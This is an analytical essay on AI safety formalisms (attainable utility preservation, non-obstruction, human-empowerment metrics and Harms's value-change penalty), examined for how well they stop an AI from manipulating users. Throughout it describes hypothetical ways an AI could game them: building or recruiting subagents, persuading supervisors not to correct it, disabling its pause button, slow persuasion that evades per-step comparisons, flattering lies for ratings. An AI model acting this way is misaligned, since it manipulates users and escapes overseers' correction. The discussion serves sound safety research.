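He then proposes the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which says that when a goal conflicts with what people want, the best ways of pursuing it tend to be catastrophic because they involve gaining power. For example, an AI built to make paperclips might take people's land, energy and computers without any hostility, because it could use them to make more paperclips. If the conjecture is right, an AI that doesn't gain power has no reason to take away people's ability to get what they want. The designer then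 doesn't need to describe human values, list the variables that matter or trace the AI's effects on distant events.

On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Turner why AUP measures the robot's abilities when a broken vase matters because of what people can no longer do. Turner answered that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. He also argued, more modestly, that if people can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much people can lose. He conceded that a robot's abilities and a person's can differ, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

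The definition of impact becomes ambiguous when the AI changes what someone wants. Suppose an assistant persuades the student that her ambition to become a doctor was vanity, and she is now content with a job she could have had anyway. Her ability to get what she wants has increased if judged by her new preferences, but decreased if judged by her old ones. This ambiguity doesn't affect AUP, because AUP doesn't measure her abilities.

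Turner's modest argument has a similar gap. An AI could persuade its supervisor that its present goal is the right one. The off-switch would still work, and the AI might still be able to pursue the right goal if she asked, but neither would be much use once she no longer wanted to correct it.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

The conjecture has some formal support. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that in a range of simplified environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, raises five challenges to such theorems, including an earlier version of Turner's. Turner doesn't claim that the best policy always gains power. On the podcast AXRP, he imagined someone who can teleport to every place on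 Earth but one. She could spend a turn upgrading her powers to reach the last place too, but for most destinations she would do better to teleport right away.

Even if most goals favour gaining power, the safety argument works only if all or nearly all catastrophes come from gaining power. A commenter in the discussion *Human values are complicated and fragile* noticed that Turner doesn't quite state this condition. A goal could tend to produce catastrophes through power-seeking and also have catastrophic policies that don't involve gaining power, which a limit on power wouldn't prevent.

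Turner considers a case of such a harm to people's minds, in which an event traumatises everyone so badly that they can no longer get what they want, while AIs and trout carry on as before. He takes this as a sign that human psychology is delicate, but he still considers people's ability to get what they want fairly robust as long as they keep their power. The traumatised people have also become worse at unrelated goals, such as making red cubes, so he concludes that they have lost power in general.

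That may be right about the people, but the AI's power has not changed, so AUP would not penalize an AI that caused the trauma as a by-product of its task. Turner could reply that the AI would have no reason to cause it, but an AI can cause a by-product without having a reason to. For example, an AI tutor rewarded for test scores might drill its students relentlessly because that raises scores, and leave them anxious and unable to enjoy the subject.

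He also restricts the conjecture to the effects of a single capable AI, leaving out what happens when many people use such systems at once. Yet Turner's dissertation opens with two possible futures, and one is of this kind. In it, thousands of narrow machine-learning systems compete for people's attention and money, as Facebook's does now, until humanity has in effect lost control of the future. He calls the details implausibly specific. Still, each of those systems could have modest power and a modest AUP penalty, while people would face all of them together.

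Turner has since added a warning to his essays on the conjecture because they treat a reward function as an AI's goal, which he now regards as a serious misconception. He thinks rewards adjust a system during training but don't necessarily become its goal. If he is right, adding a penalty on power to the reward doesn't guarantee that the AI will avoid power.

### Shah's objection

If the set of auxiliary goals is fixed, a clever AI could look for ways to gain power without increasing its measured ability to achieve any of them. Turner imagines an AI that builds a machine to watch it. If the AI ever starts to pursue an auxiliary goal, the machine limits it to its original ability to achieve that goal. The measured ability therefore never rises, however much power the AI gains for its real task.

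In 2020 he proposed using the AI's own task as the only auxiliary goal, since an AI can't become better at its task without becoming better at its task. The revised penalty is

λ · max(V_after(a) − V_after(∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V_after(a) is the task reward the AI could expect from the next state onwards if it took action a now, and V_after(∅) is the same quantity if it did nothing. The penalty counts only increases in this quantity, which excludes present reward, so the AI is free to collect reward now. The denominator is what the AI would lose by wasting a turn. Dividing by it keeps the penalty substantial even when one action makes little difference to a powerful AI. This should help with the student who is equally easy to recruit today or next week, provided that recruiting her serves the task.

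The change creates a new gap because it exempts immediate reward. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the exemption is safe only if it is safe for an AI to take whatever reward is available at each step. If the reward is a student's rating, the AI may earn it immediately by telling a flattering lie, without making the next rating easier to get.

The revised formula penalises the AI for changing its ability to pursue its own goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned why this should protect a person's ability to pursue hers. If impact on a person is a change in how well she can get what she wants, then to avoid catastrophe the AI needs a penalty for changing her ability to pursue her goals. The AI's goals are assumed to differ from hers, since an AI that shared them would need no impact penalty.

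One reason he could think of was that the AI's general power might underlie both. If that power stayed low, anyone could pursue their own goals about as well as if the AI weren't there, and he thought a penalty that really kept it low would probably work. But he doubted that limiting the AI's ability at its own task would keep its power low, unless the penalty was so heavy that the AI did nothing.

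For example, the tutor rewarded for test scores may get no better at raising them even as its students become much worse at thinking for themselves.

Shah also doubted that an AI could pursue a goal over time without becoming more able to achieve it, since most useful plans begin by improving one's position. Turner replied that a factory owner can tell a manager to make plenty of paperclips this month and threaten to fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also contrasted a plan to make ten paperclips a day with one that has the same output but involves taking over the planet and controlling a conglomerate that could make millions.

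Shah thought the instruction made sense only because the owner had named the forbidden acts and he already understood them. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, buy a factory, make people work longer hours, find steel that led to fewer defects, or use effective propaganda to get other people to hand over their paperclips. Turner called these good questions and wanted to answer them more fully later, but he still thought there was a natural concept behind the example.

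The revised formula partly addresses propaganda. If the campaign brings in paperclips today and people then forget it, the manager has collected a reward without gaining any lasting ability. If it creates a public that will keep giving, he has become better able to get paperclips later, and the penalty applies. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the campaign was honest, so an honest appeal that won loyal donors would be penalized more than a swindle that worked once.

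### The textbook and the solar cell

A penalty on gaining power may also penalize an AI for learning, since knowledge can increase its power. One reader raised this with Turner, using the example of an AI that has to invent a better solar cell and starts by reading a materials science textbook. Turner answered that the penalty depends on how much power the reading would bring compared with other plans. The AI subtracts a multiple of the power gain from its score, so it can accept some gain if the result is good enough. In Turner's sketch of a well-behaved paperclip maker, the AI reads a beginner's book on paperclips and makes a few more of them.

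Much of what an assistant learns is about its users. Over a year of conversations, it could find out when the student is tired, whose approval she wants and which kinds of argument she never checks. A tutor needs some of this knowledge to teach her well, but the same knowledge would help it manipulate her. AUP would penalise this knowledge, like the materials science, insofar as it made other goals easier to achieve.

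Another reader worried that AUP seemed to forbid inventing the solar cell, because a great invention would make the AI's owner richer and more powerful than other people. Turner replied that the idealised version doesn't directly penalise power that the user gains. A tutor could therefore help the student become better at everything she does without being penalised for it.

The exception is an ability that she can use against the assistant. The philosophy lesson made her harder to mislead, so the assistant can no longer achieve some goals through her as easily. Under the original formula, which counts losses as well as gains, this adds to the penalty. The 2020 version counts only gains, so this loss no longer counts against teaching her.

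The exemption for users also has a drawback. If the owner gains power by using the AI to persuade millions of voters, AUP does not directly penalize this as long as the AI itself ends up no more capable. Turner expected competition to weaken even the remaining restrictions. He said on AXRP that firms free to choose how much impact to allow their AIs would each have a reason to allow a little more.

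### Subagents and converts

AUP measures what the AI could do. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes how an AI could exploit this. In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward if any robot reaches a blue button, and the penalty depends on how easily the robot itself could get a red button pressed. The parts of a second robot, the subagent, lie nearby.

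The first robot builds the subagent and programs it to do nothing for two turns, after which it can take any action. During construction, the first robot can still walk to the red button as easily as before, so its measured power doesn't change. Once the subagent is running, the first robot does nothing from then on. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for doing nothing is always zero, so the subagent can act without restriction.

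The trick works less well when the baseline is inaction from the beginning, but a subagent can still take routes that the first robot would be penalized for taking. This depends on how much the first robot controls the subagent. If the subagent would go to the red button on command, the first robot's measured power would go up, because it could get the button pressed by shouting. The first robot therefore has a reason to give up control. Armstrong compares the independent subagent to a boulder that someone has set rolling, since it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved if it had decided to turn.

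A persuaded person can play a similar role. The obedient helper in the earlier table raised the penalty because the assistant could send her across town with a parcel. Suppose the assistant instead turns her into an opponent of factory farming who campaigns for years on her own initiative and would refuse to carry parcels. The auxiliary values hardly change, so AUP would assign little penalty, even though she keeps campaigning while the assistant sits idle.

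People make poor subagents in some ways. Armstrong's robot writes an exact program for its subagent and makes it hard to change, but an AI can't program the student like this. She may lose interest, argue with the cause or tell a friend how she came to join it. The most precise versions of the trick seem infeasible with a person, such as a subagent that holds back its maker for exactly one turn so that building it never appears to improve the maker's prospects.

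But an AI may not need that much precision. Armstrong notes that a subagent is worth building if it lowers the penalty at all. People also routinely keep conditional promises, such as "if you don't hear from me by Friday, send the letter", and an AI that recruits a person doesn't have to build a subagent.

The 2020 version should penalize many conversions, because a person who campaigns for the AI's task improves the AI's prospects of achieving it. Turner accepted that subagents remained a problem even for this version. He expected a better design to solve it, as had happened with earlier objections to AUP, but he granted that the problem had survived all his other changes, which suggested it was harder. Armstrong traces the problem to a more general cause. If a penalty depends on what an AI could do in future, the AI can lower it by restricting its own future actions. For instance, it could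 persuade its users to refuse certain requests from it, which would reduce its measured power without undoing anything it had already set in motion.

### Which changes in people count

Turner told AXRP that he didn't think AUP really helped against manipulation, except where an AI would manipulate people to gain power. The table applies that rule to changes in the student, assuming the AI foresees them and has no other chance to cause them. The last column also assumes that the changes that make the AI more powerful help with the task.

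| Change in the student | Effect on the AI's power | Original AUP | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will now do whatever the AI asks | Rises | Penalty | Penalty |
| She was about to switch it off and now won't | Rises | Penalty | Penalty |
| She has learned to find flaws in its arguments | Falls | Penalty | None |
| She eats less meat | Hardly changes | Almost none | Almost none |
| She has lost confidence and dropped out | Hardly changes | Almost none | Almost none |

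Beliefs, preferences, motivation and capabilities all appear in the table, so AUP doesn't favour one kind of change in a person over another. The wording of the second row matters, though. If she had no plan to switch the AI off, and it persuades her that nobody ever should, its power after a simulated week of inaction is the same with or without the conversation. The penalty appears only if the simulation runs long enough to include the day she would otherwise have decided to switch it off.

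The last two rows get the same score because neither her lunches nor her degree is useful to the AI. One row may describe a considered choice and the other a disaster, but a penalty could distinguish them only if it measured what she herself can still do.

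## Measures of the human's power

Several researchers have tried to measure a person's abilities directly, either as a test for an AI to pass or as a quantity for it to increase. Such a measure could distinguish the student who eats less meat from the one who has dropped out, since only the second can do much less than before.

### Non-obstruction

Turner calls an AI non-obstructive if turning it on leaves people at least as able to achieve every goal in some broad set S. For each goal P in the set, he requires

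V_P(pol(P), on) ≥ V_P(pol(P), off)

V_P is the expected score of the result under goal P. The function pol takes a goal and returns the policy the person would follow if she had that goal. If P is "paint the walls blue", pol(P) is her best plan for getting blue walls. The AI's own policy is the same for every P, so the AI can serve different goals only by responding to what she does.

In Turner's simplest example, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If she turns it on, the AI chooses instead, and pancakes become a third option. An AI that always picks pancakes suits people who like pancakes best and obstructs everyone else. Any other fixed choice also obstructs somebody, so an AI can pass the test only if her actions still affect the outcome. A calculator passes, but a dictator AI that learned human values perfectly on its first day would fail for most goals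 other than those values.

Because pol describes what this particular person would do, the result also depends on how capable she is. Turner notes that a paperclip-maximizing AI would barely obstruct people much smarter than it. By the same reasoning, a persuasive chatbot might pass the test when the user is an expert but fail it when the user is a child.

Turner allows for tiny losses and excludes silly goals such as "nobody ever turns on an AI". He offers the inequality as a way of thinking about AI, not as a training objective, because nobody can write down pol for a real person.

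### Blue shoes

Suppose Turner asks an AI to help him buy shoes, and he would end up with blue ones whatever he had originally wanted. He concludes that the AI is probably manipulating him. The inequality detects this without defining manipulation, because a buyer who wanted red shoes does worse with the AI than without it, whether the AI lied, flattered him or hid the red shoes. Turner suspects that a formula can capture manipulation only indirectly, as this one does.

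An AI that directs everyone to do the same thing can still pass a measure of human power. For example, a fire warden who directs everyone to one exit would pass, because leaving a burning building serves nearly every goal.

The test is less clear when the AI changes the person's goal. Suppose a buyer comes in for red shoes, and the AI makes her sincerely want blue ones. If pol(P) is a fixed plan for getting red shoes, the calculation ignores her change of mind and has her buy red shoes, so the AI passes. If pol(P) is what someone who started out wanting red shoes would really do, she buys blue ones, which counts as a failure to get red ones, so the AI fails. Turner describes pol(P) as the person's best plan, which suggests a fixed plan. But he also writes that manipulative AIs trick people's policies into outcomes they wouldn't endorse on reflection, which makes sense only if the policy can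 be led away from its goal.

If pol(P) includes changes of mind, the test has the opposite fault and penalizes even sound persuasion. A student who wants burgers before a philosophy lesson and lentils after it fails by her original standard, even if the argument was sound and she is glad she heard it. The AI must pass for every goal in S, so serving her new wish to live by her conclusions can't offset the failure on burgers. The designer could remove burgers from S, but he would then be deciding which of her goals deserve protection.

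### What people would do without the AI

The inequality also depends on what happens when the AI is off. One reader objected that people might reboot it and try again. The scenario with the AI off would then still include the AI, or something very like it, so people's abilities would look almost the same on both sides of the inequality, however obstructive the AI was. The reader added that this argument might be nonsense.

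Turner replied that he meant a more ordinary comparison, with what people could achieve by their own efforts. He suggested limiting the comparison to a month or so to exclude unrelated disasters, such as a different AI destroying civilisation soon afterwards.

The rebooting problem also arises with ordinary chatbots, since a student who closes one flattering chatbot may open another. Comparing the first chatbot with her own unaided efforts avoids this problem. The time limit is harder to accept when measuring changes in people. A student can't become a doctor within a month, with or without an AI, so comparing results after one month wouldn't show that an assistant had talked her out of trying.

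### Actual and believed ability

Another reader asked Turner whether an AI should protect what a person can actually achieve or what she believes she can achieve. Some people sincerely believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. If an AI protected what these people believe they can achieve, it could deceive them, because it would only have to keep them convinced that they could make ghosts happy. To protect their actual ability instead, it would have to work out what that means when there are no ghosts.

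Turner agreed that this was a problem and gave a more dangerous example, in which a driver is heading for a cliff. If she keeps thinking, she will notice, and her estimate of what she can achieve will drop. An AI meant to keep that estimate high has a reason to distract her. He concluded that the formulas weren't yet good enough to use directly as an AI's objective.

An AI tutor could do something similar, though less dramatically. Telling a student that her essay is weak lowers her estimate of her prospects but makes her better able to improve them, while praising the essay does the reverse.

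A person's beliefs can affect what they are able to do. A student who wrongly believes she will fail an exam may not sit it, and then she can't pass. Turner's inequality accounts for this if pol describes what she would actually do, but a measure of what she could do in principle would not.

### Queen Alice's dinner

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to define power by how far a person's values affect the world through her actions. His example is Queen Alice, whose servants bring her dinner. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her local power, meaning her power in this situation and with these tastes, is

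local power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here v is Alice's real scoring of the dishes, and the formula uses it to score both dinners. Dinner d is what the servants serve when Alice orders according to her real tastes. Dinner d′ is what they serve when the order comes from an imaginary Alice with randomly drawn tastes, v′. In both cases, anything the servants learn from a source other than the order, such as her face, reflects v′. The formula therefore isolates the difference that her order makes.

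If careless servants bring the dish she ordered 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, she gets pizza on 64.5% of evenings and each of the other dishes on 17.75%. Her average score is 44.5. The imaginary Alice is equally likely to get any dish, so her average score is 13.3, the mean of 80, 10 and −50.

| Servants | Score after Alice's order | Score after the imaginary order | Local power |
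|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 44.5 | 13.3 | about 31 |
| Competent, always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | between 56 and 57 |
| Read her wishes and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

In the last row, the real Alice gets pizza every night. Her power is still zero because the servants would have brought the same dish whatever she said. Harms wanted this result, since a person whose orders have no effect is powerless even when she likes what she gets. An assistant that guessed everything a student wanted and arranged it without being asked would leave the student powerless in the same way.

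The formula also applies to the shoe example. If pizza is easiest for an AI to provide and the AI makes Alice order it regardless of her tastes, her orders no longer depend on her values, and her power is again zero.

### The minus sign

Harms now calls this formalism critically flawed. The flaw is that the formula subtracts the second term, so an AI can raise the score by making d′ worse as well as by making d better, which is what he intended.

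An invented addition to the dinner example shows how. Suppose the kitchen also has a bucket of slops that anyone would score at −100, and that Alice now always orders her favourite. Competent servants give her a local power of 80 − 13.3, or 66.7. Now suppose the servants can read her wishes, and bring her slops if her order matches them and whatever she ordered if it doesn't. The first term pairs an order for pizza with someone else's wishes. These match a third of the time, so she gets slops a third of the time and the average is 20. In the second term, the imaginary Alice orders what she wants and always gets slops, so the term is −100. Her local power rises to 20 − (−100), or 120.

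The real Alice orders pizza because she wants it, and she gets slops. Harms showed that, in general, an AI with enough control over the world could maximise his measure by obeying people only when their instructions didn't reflect their values. Since instructions usually do reflect them, the result would be terrible for almost everyone. He had intended the subtraction only to set a sensible zero point.

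He considered dropping the second term, but the AI would then have a reason to fill gaps in unclear instructions with whatever the majority of possible values favour, which might include gathering power for itself. He eventually recommended discarding the formalism except as a cautionary example.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes that an AI model's overriding goal should be to empower a designated person, its principal, to guide and correct it. The paper is a research plan and contains no results. It lists five training methods, including reinforcement learning on a formal metric, for which it cites Harms's work. Harms had warned from the start against building AI training around his formulas, and he expected carefully chosen examples of good behaviour to work better.

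### Rewarding an AI for human empowerment

Another line of work applies the information-theoretic definition of empowerment to the person. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added a reward for human empowerment to any other reward the assistant had, to avoid guessing the person's goal. In one of its examples, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer her goal opens door B by mistake. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase her empowerment, because A is too narrow for her and D leads to the same place as C.

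Du and colleagues then surrounded a simulated person with blocks that only the assistant could move. When the assistant inferred the person's goal from two candidates and the true goal was not among them, the person reached it in 55% of trials, partly because the assistant sometimes pushed a block on top of it. With the empowerment reward, the person succeeded every time but took longer. When the list of candidates was short and included the true goal, inferring the goal was just as reliable and faster.

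They also tested the method on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls but didn't know where the flags were. Empowerment took too long to compute exactly, so they rewarded the copilot for the spread of places the lander could reach in ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the reward.

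This shows that the reward can help real people at a task, but it is weak evidence that the reward increases their own abilities. The player and the copilot steered the same craft, so the measure covered what they could do together. Players rated their control higher with the new copilot, but the difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. When the empowerment reward was too large, the copilot overrode the player's attempts to land and hovered, because a hovering lander can still go in many directions.

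People face the same conflict whenever they commit themselves to something. For example, a couple who have a child can no longer travel as freely. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, don't want an assistant to discourage families from having children, but acknowledge that maximising empowerment could conflict with such a choice.

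Their version, called effective empowerment, uses what the person actually does:

effective empowerment = E[Σ γ^t · I(action at step t; later state)]

I is mutual information, and γ is a discount factor. Du and colleagues had started from the usual definition, which takes a maximum over all the ways she might act. The newer measure is easier to estimate, but it treats settled preferences oddly, because the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of her actions. Suppose a student is equally likely to choose the burger or the salad at lunch. Her choice can carry one bit of information. If a philosophy lesson then convinces her to always choose the salad, her choice carries none, even though the burger is still available. An assistant that maximised this measure could therefore have a reason to keep her undecided.

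Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and getting what one wants. If the horizon is long enough,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) · J

J is the person's average reward over the goals she might have, β is how reliably she picks the better action, and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over everything a person could want and that every state is reachable. The guarantee is for the average goal, so it may not hold for hers. The spread of goals is also fixed in advance, so the theorem doesn't apply to an assistant that changes what she wants.

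In tests on Overcooked, a cooking game, their assistant scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 39 for one that tried to infer the reward. Its partner was a program that imitated human players, and they ran no tests with real people.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals directly. Their measure of one person's power is

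W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability that she would achieve goal g if she had that goal, and the sum runs over all her possible goals. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliable outcomes. With ζ at 2, someone who can bring about either of two results with certainty has log₂ 2, or 1 bit, of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results in all, she can achieve each result with a probability of at most one half, and her power is log₂ (4 × 0.25), or 0 bits.

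V(g) depends on what she knows and how well she decides, so a skill that nobody has taught her doesn't count. An AI that maximises W has a reason to explain itself, to ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, and to avoid overwhelming her with choices. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β again measures how reliably she chooses. This is about six when β and ζ are both 2. They also expect such an AI to teach people useful skills. The philosophy lesson would count in the AI's favour to the extent that it improved the student's reasoning.

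They tested the idea in a small gridworld in which a locked door separated a simulated person from most of the grid. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham's analysis of other situations is less reassuring. The AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would leave everyone less able to achieve their goals. For example, it might convince neighbours that everyone else is saving water so that they save water too. It might also disable its own pause button if it believed that it greatly increased human power. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. This reasoning depends on how well the formula measures power, and they call for independent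 researchers to look for failures in the whole approach.

### Why power doesn't protect values

None of these objectives gives special weight to a person's current goal. Heitzig and Potham leave it out deliberately, because preferences change and are hard to infer, and because an AI that assumes a person's goal could change at any time has a reason to stay open to correction.

Because of this omission, an AI can replace her goal without lowering her power. Suppose a student wants to be a doctor, but would be certain to succeed if she chose to become a doctor, a teacher, an engineer or a lawyer. If these are the only goals that count, her power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. An assistant then persuades her, honestly or dishonestly, that she would rather teach. All four careers are still open to her, so her power is still 2 bits.

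Harms ran into the same problem when he first considered drawing the imaginary Alice's tastes from those Alice was actually likely to have. An AI could then raise her local power by making her tastes more random. He therefore fixed the distribution in advance, giving simpler tastes more weight, and also used it for the real tastes when averaging local power into a general measure. This removes the reward for making Alice's values more random but does not penalize changing them.

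Changing a person's values can even increase her power. Harms warned that an AI which maximised power would reshape someone's values completely if that helped. For instance, it might give Alice entirely new tastes along with the ability to order without mistakes, and the formula would record only the improvement in her ordering. An assistant could also make a person more powerful by talking her out of her honesty, because someone who refuses to lie has fewer ways to get most things.

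Protecting a person's values requires a separate term. The one Harms added compares the person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe others will do and what those others are likely to do, but this would deter only lies about what others will do.

### Whose power

Measures of a person's power can also count power over other people. If an assistant teaches a tenant to negotiate, she may pay less rent, which reduces her landlord's income. If it helps a politician persuade voters, the voters become part of the world that his actions control, and the information-theoretic measures would give him a higher score when the public is more suggestible. Myers and colleagues assume a single human, but they point out that a designer could easily choose one person to empower, or reverse the sign and use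 the method to weaken political opponents.

Potham and Harms accept much of this risk because their AI serves a designated principal. In one of their training examples, an AI refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead. They mark this as a failure because the AI is pursuing something other than its principal's power. The pamphlet is meant to change its readers' beliefs, and the goal of empowering the principal does not protect them. Potham and Harms do call for technical limits on harmful actions whatever the principal commands, but these limits have to be imposed separately from the goal.

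Heitzig and Potham add up everyone's power in a way that favours people who have little. If X is the effective number of goals that a person can reach, so that W = log₂ X, the AI's reward at each moment is

U = −(Σ 1/X)^η

The sum runs over all the people, and η (eta) is slightly above 1 so that the AI spreads power over time as well. If two people have two options each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI takes away one person's last real choice, her X falls to 1 and her term in the sum rises to 1. The total then exceeds 1 however many options the other person gains, so his gain can't make up for her loss.

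This measure protects people less when they have more options. If two people each have many options, the AI can raise the measure by taking one option from the first person and giving two to the second. The formula doesn't account for which option the first person loses, so that option could be the career she wanted.

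## Penalties on change in a person's values

The most direct way to protect the career the student wanted is to penalise the AI for changing what she wants. Harms warns that without such a penalty, even an AI meant to help people get what they want might give them desires that are easy to satisfy, such as a desire for paperclips. His proposal compares two forecasts of a person's values, one for the AI's planned behaviour and one for a world in which it does nothing, and lowers the AI's score when they differ.

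### Harms's two formulas

Harms began with the idea that manipulation is roughly the opposite of empowerment. He defined empowerment as the power a person has under the AI's policy π, minus the power she would have under the null policy π₀, using the power formula from Queen Alice's dinner. To protect her values as well, he added a second factor:

manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1

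V stands for the person's values, and P(V | π) gives the probability of each possible set of values if the AI follows π. The similarity function sim equals 1 when the two distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as they overlap less. The numerator is 1 plus any power she loses. An AI that doesn't reduce her power or change her values therefore scores 1/1 − 1, or 0. Either harm alone raises the score, so hiding her bus pass would count as manipulation even if her values stayed the same.

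The quantity that the AI should maximise is

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Corrigibility here means keeping a person, the principal, able to guide and correct the AI. The AI's score is the power it gives her multiplied by how similar her values remain to the baseline. Harms multiplied the two factors because he didn't know how many units of power a given change in values should be worth. But multiplying them still sets a trade-off. An AI that halves the similarity gets the same score if it doubles the power it gives her, and if it can triple her power that way, the measure implies that it should.

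The product also gives odd results when the person loses power. If she loses 10 units and her values don't change, the score is −10, but if the AI also changes her values enough to halve the similarity, the score improves to −5. An AI with no other goal would avoid both outcomes by doing nothing, which scores 0, but an AI that also earned a reward for some task might cause one of them.

### A lesson and a propaganda campaign

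As an example of sim, Harms suggests exp(−D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σ P(v | π) · ln(P(v | π) / P(v | π₀))

In an invented example, a student's main value can be convenience, compassion for animals, or loyalty to a political movement. An AI assistant can give her an honest philosophy lesson or show her the movement's propaganda. Either would increase her power by 10 units, because the lesson would improve her reasoning and the propaganda would give her useful contacts.

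| What the assistant does | Convenience | Animals | Movement | Similarity | Manipulation | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest lesson | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.78 | 0.28 | 7.8 |
| Propaganda | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.78 | 0.28 | 7.8 |
| Honest lesson, then pressure to restore her old values | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0 | 10 |

For both the lesson and the propaganda, D is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.2), or about 0.25. The formula uses only the probabilities, so D does not depend on which value gained 30 points or how. D would be the same if the assistant had used faked photographs to persuade the student to care about animal welfare.

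The power factor can distinguish the lesson from the propaganda if the propaganda weakens her. Suppose the movement cut her off from her friends and left her 2 units of power below the baseline. The manipulation score would rise from 0.28 to about 2.9. But plenty of propaganda leaves people energetic, well connected and good at getting things done.

The comparison can also miss a change completely. Suppose the forecast gives a 50% chance that she cares most about her family and a 50% chance that she cares most about her career. A policy that would switch her to the other value, whichever she started with, leaves both probabilities at 50%. The similarity is 1, although what she cares about most is certain to change.

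### Growth, protection and undoing

Harms himself pointed out that the similarity factor discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by something as harmless as talking about the history of philosophy, but he knew of no better formula. An assistant that maximised his corrigibility score would still have an incentive to teach the student to reason, since this makes her more powerful, but it would score highest by using examples she could not care about.

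AI safety writer Wei Dai noticed that the penalty also discourages the AI from protecting people against other manipulators. Suppose an advertising campaign is about to move the student's probabilities from 60%, 20% and 20% to 20%, 20% and 60%. If the assistant does nothing, the campaign will persuade her, so the baseline is the student with her new values. If she asks the assistant to block the advertisements and it does, she keeps her old values, the similarity falls to 0.64, and the assistant receives a larger penalty than it would for converting her.

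Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse than Dai had described. The AI couldn't even give people a general tool, such as a fortress, that they might use to keep manipulators away. In the extreme case, it might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would have influenced them if the AI weren't there.

In the last row of the table, the AI gets its best score by giving the lesson and then reversing the change in the student's values, since she keeps the extra power and the similarity returns to 1. Harms recognised this problem too, and thought his formula might lead an AI to brainwash people into unlearning whatever they had come to value because of it. This is the same offsetting problem as with the rescued vase, except that the AI would have to alter a person's mind to undo its effect.

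### The world without the AI

Dai also asked how the world and people's values would develop in the baseline, where the AI does nothing. Harms had considered this in his original proposal. People who found that their AI did nothing would presumably switch it off and build one that worked. If the replacement went on to change their values over the years, those changes would be part of the baseline, and the real AI would have a reason to reproduce them. This reasoning is self-reinforcing, because if the real AI would reproduce the changes, a replacement of the same design probably would too.

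More generally, Dai had long been sceptical of proposals that promise a controllable AI without first working out what human values are, because an AI that doesn't understand people's values can hardly avoid manipulating them. The flaws in the similarity factor seemed to him to confirm this, and he saw essentially no progress on the problem over the years. Harms conceded that his AI would need at least a rough understanding of human values to avoid disrupting them, but he still thought it an advantage that the designers wouldn't need to supply one in advance. That would probably save the designers work, but someone would still have to judge whether the AI's rough understanding is good enough.

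### One minute at a time

Harms responded to the problem with the baseline by comparing values over a shorter time. He imagined an AI that tosses a quantum coin every minute, with a one in 10³⁰ chance that the result makes it freeze for that minute. The AI compares the person's values under its planned action with the values she would have if it froze now. This is close to comparing them with her current values.

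The shorter comparison deals with several of the objections. Nobody would build a replacement AI within a minute, so a replacement doesn't affect the comparison. The AI can also build the fortress if its principal asks for one, because her values over the next minute will be nearly the same whether or not it lays another brick. After a year inside the fortress, her values may be far from what they would have been outside, but the AI never compares the two.

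Slow persuasion escapes the penalty for the same reason. Suppose an assistant moves 0.1 percentage points of probability from convenience to the political movement in each conversation. After 300 conversations, the student has gone from 60%, 20% and 20% to 30%, 20% and 50%, as in the propaganda row of the table. Comparing the end with the beginning gives a divergence of 0.25. If the assistant instead compares the student's probabilities after each conversation with those just before it, the 300 divergences add up to about 0.0008. For small shifts, this kind of divergence grows with the square of the shift, so dividing a change into 300 steps makes the total roughly 300 times smaller.

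A measure that grew in proportion to each shift would not have this flaw, since 300 small shifts in the same direction would add up to the large one. But the AI would then have to keep a running total. Harms concentrated on the present partly because, in an earlier version that gave every moment equal weight, an order to make paperclips on the first day would have stayed in effect no matter how often the principal later withdrew it. He suggested that a little smoothing over time might help, perhaps with a separate penalty for manipulating the principal's past and future selves, but he didn't develop the idea.

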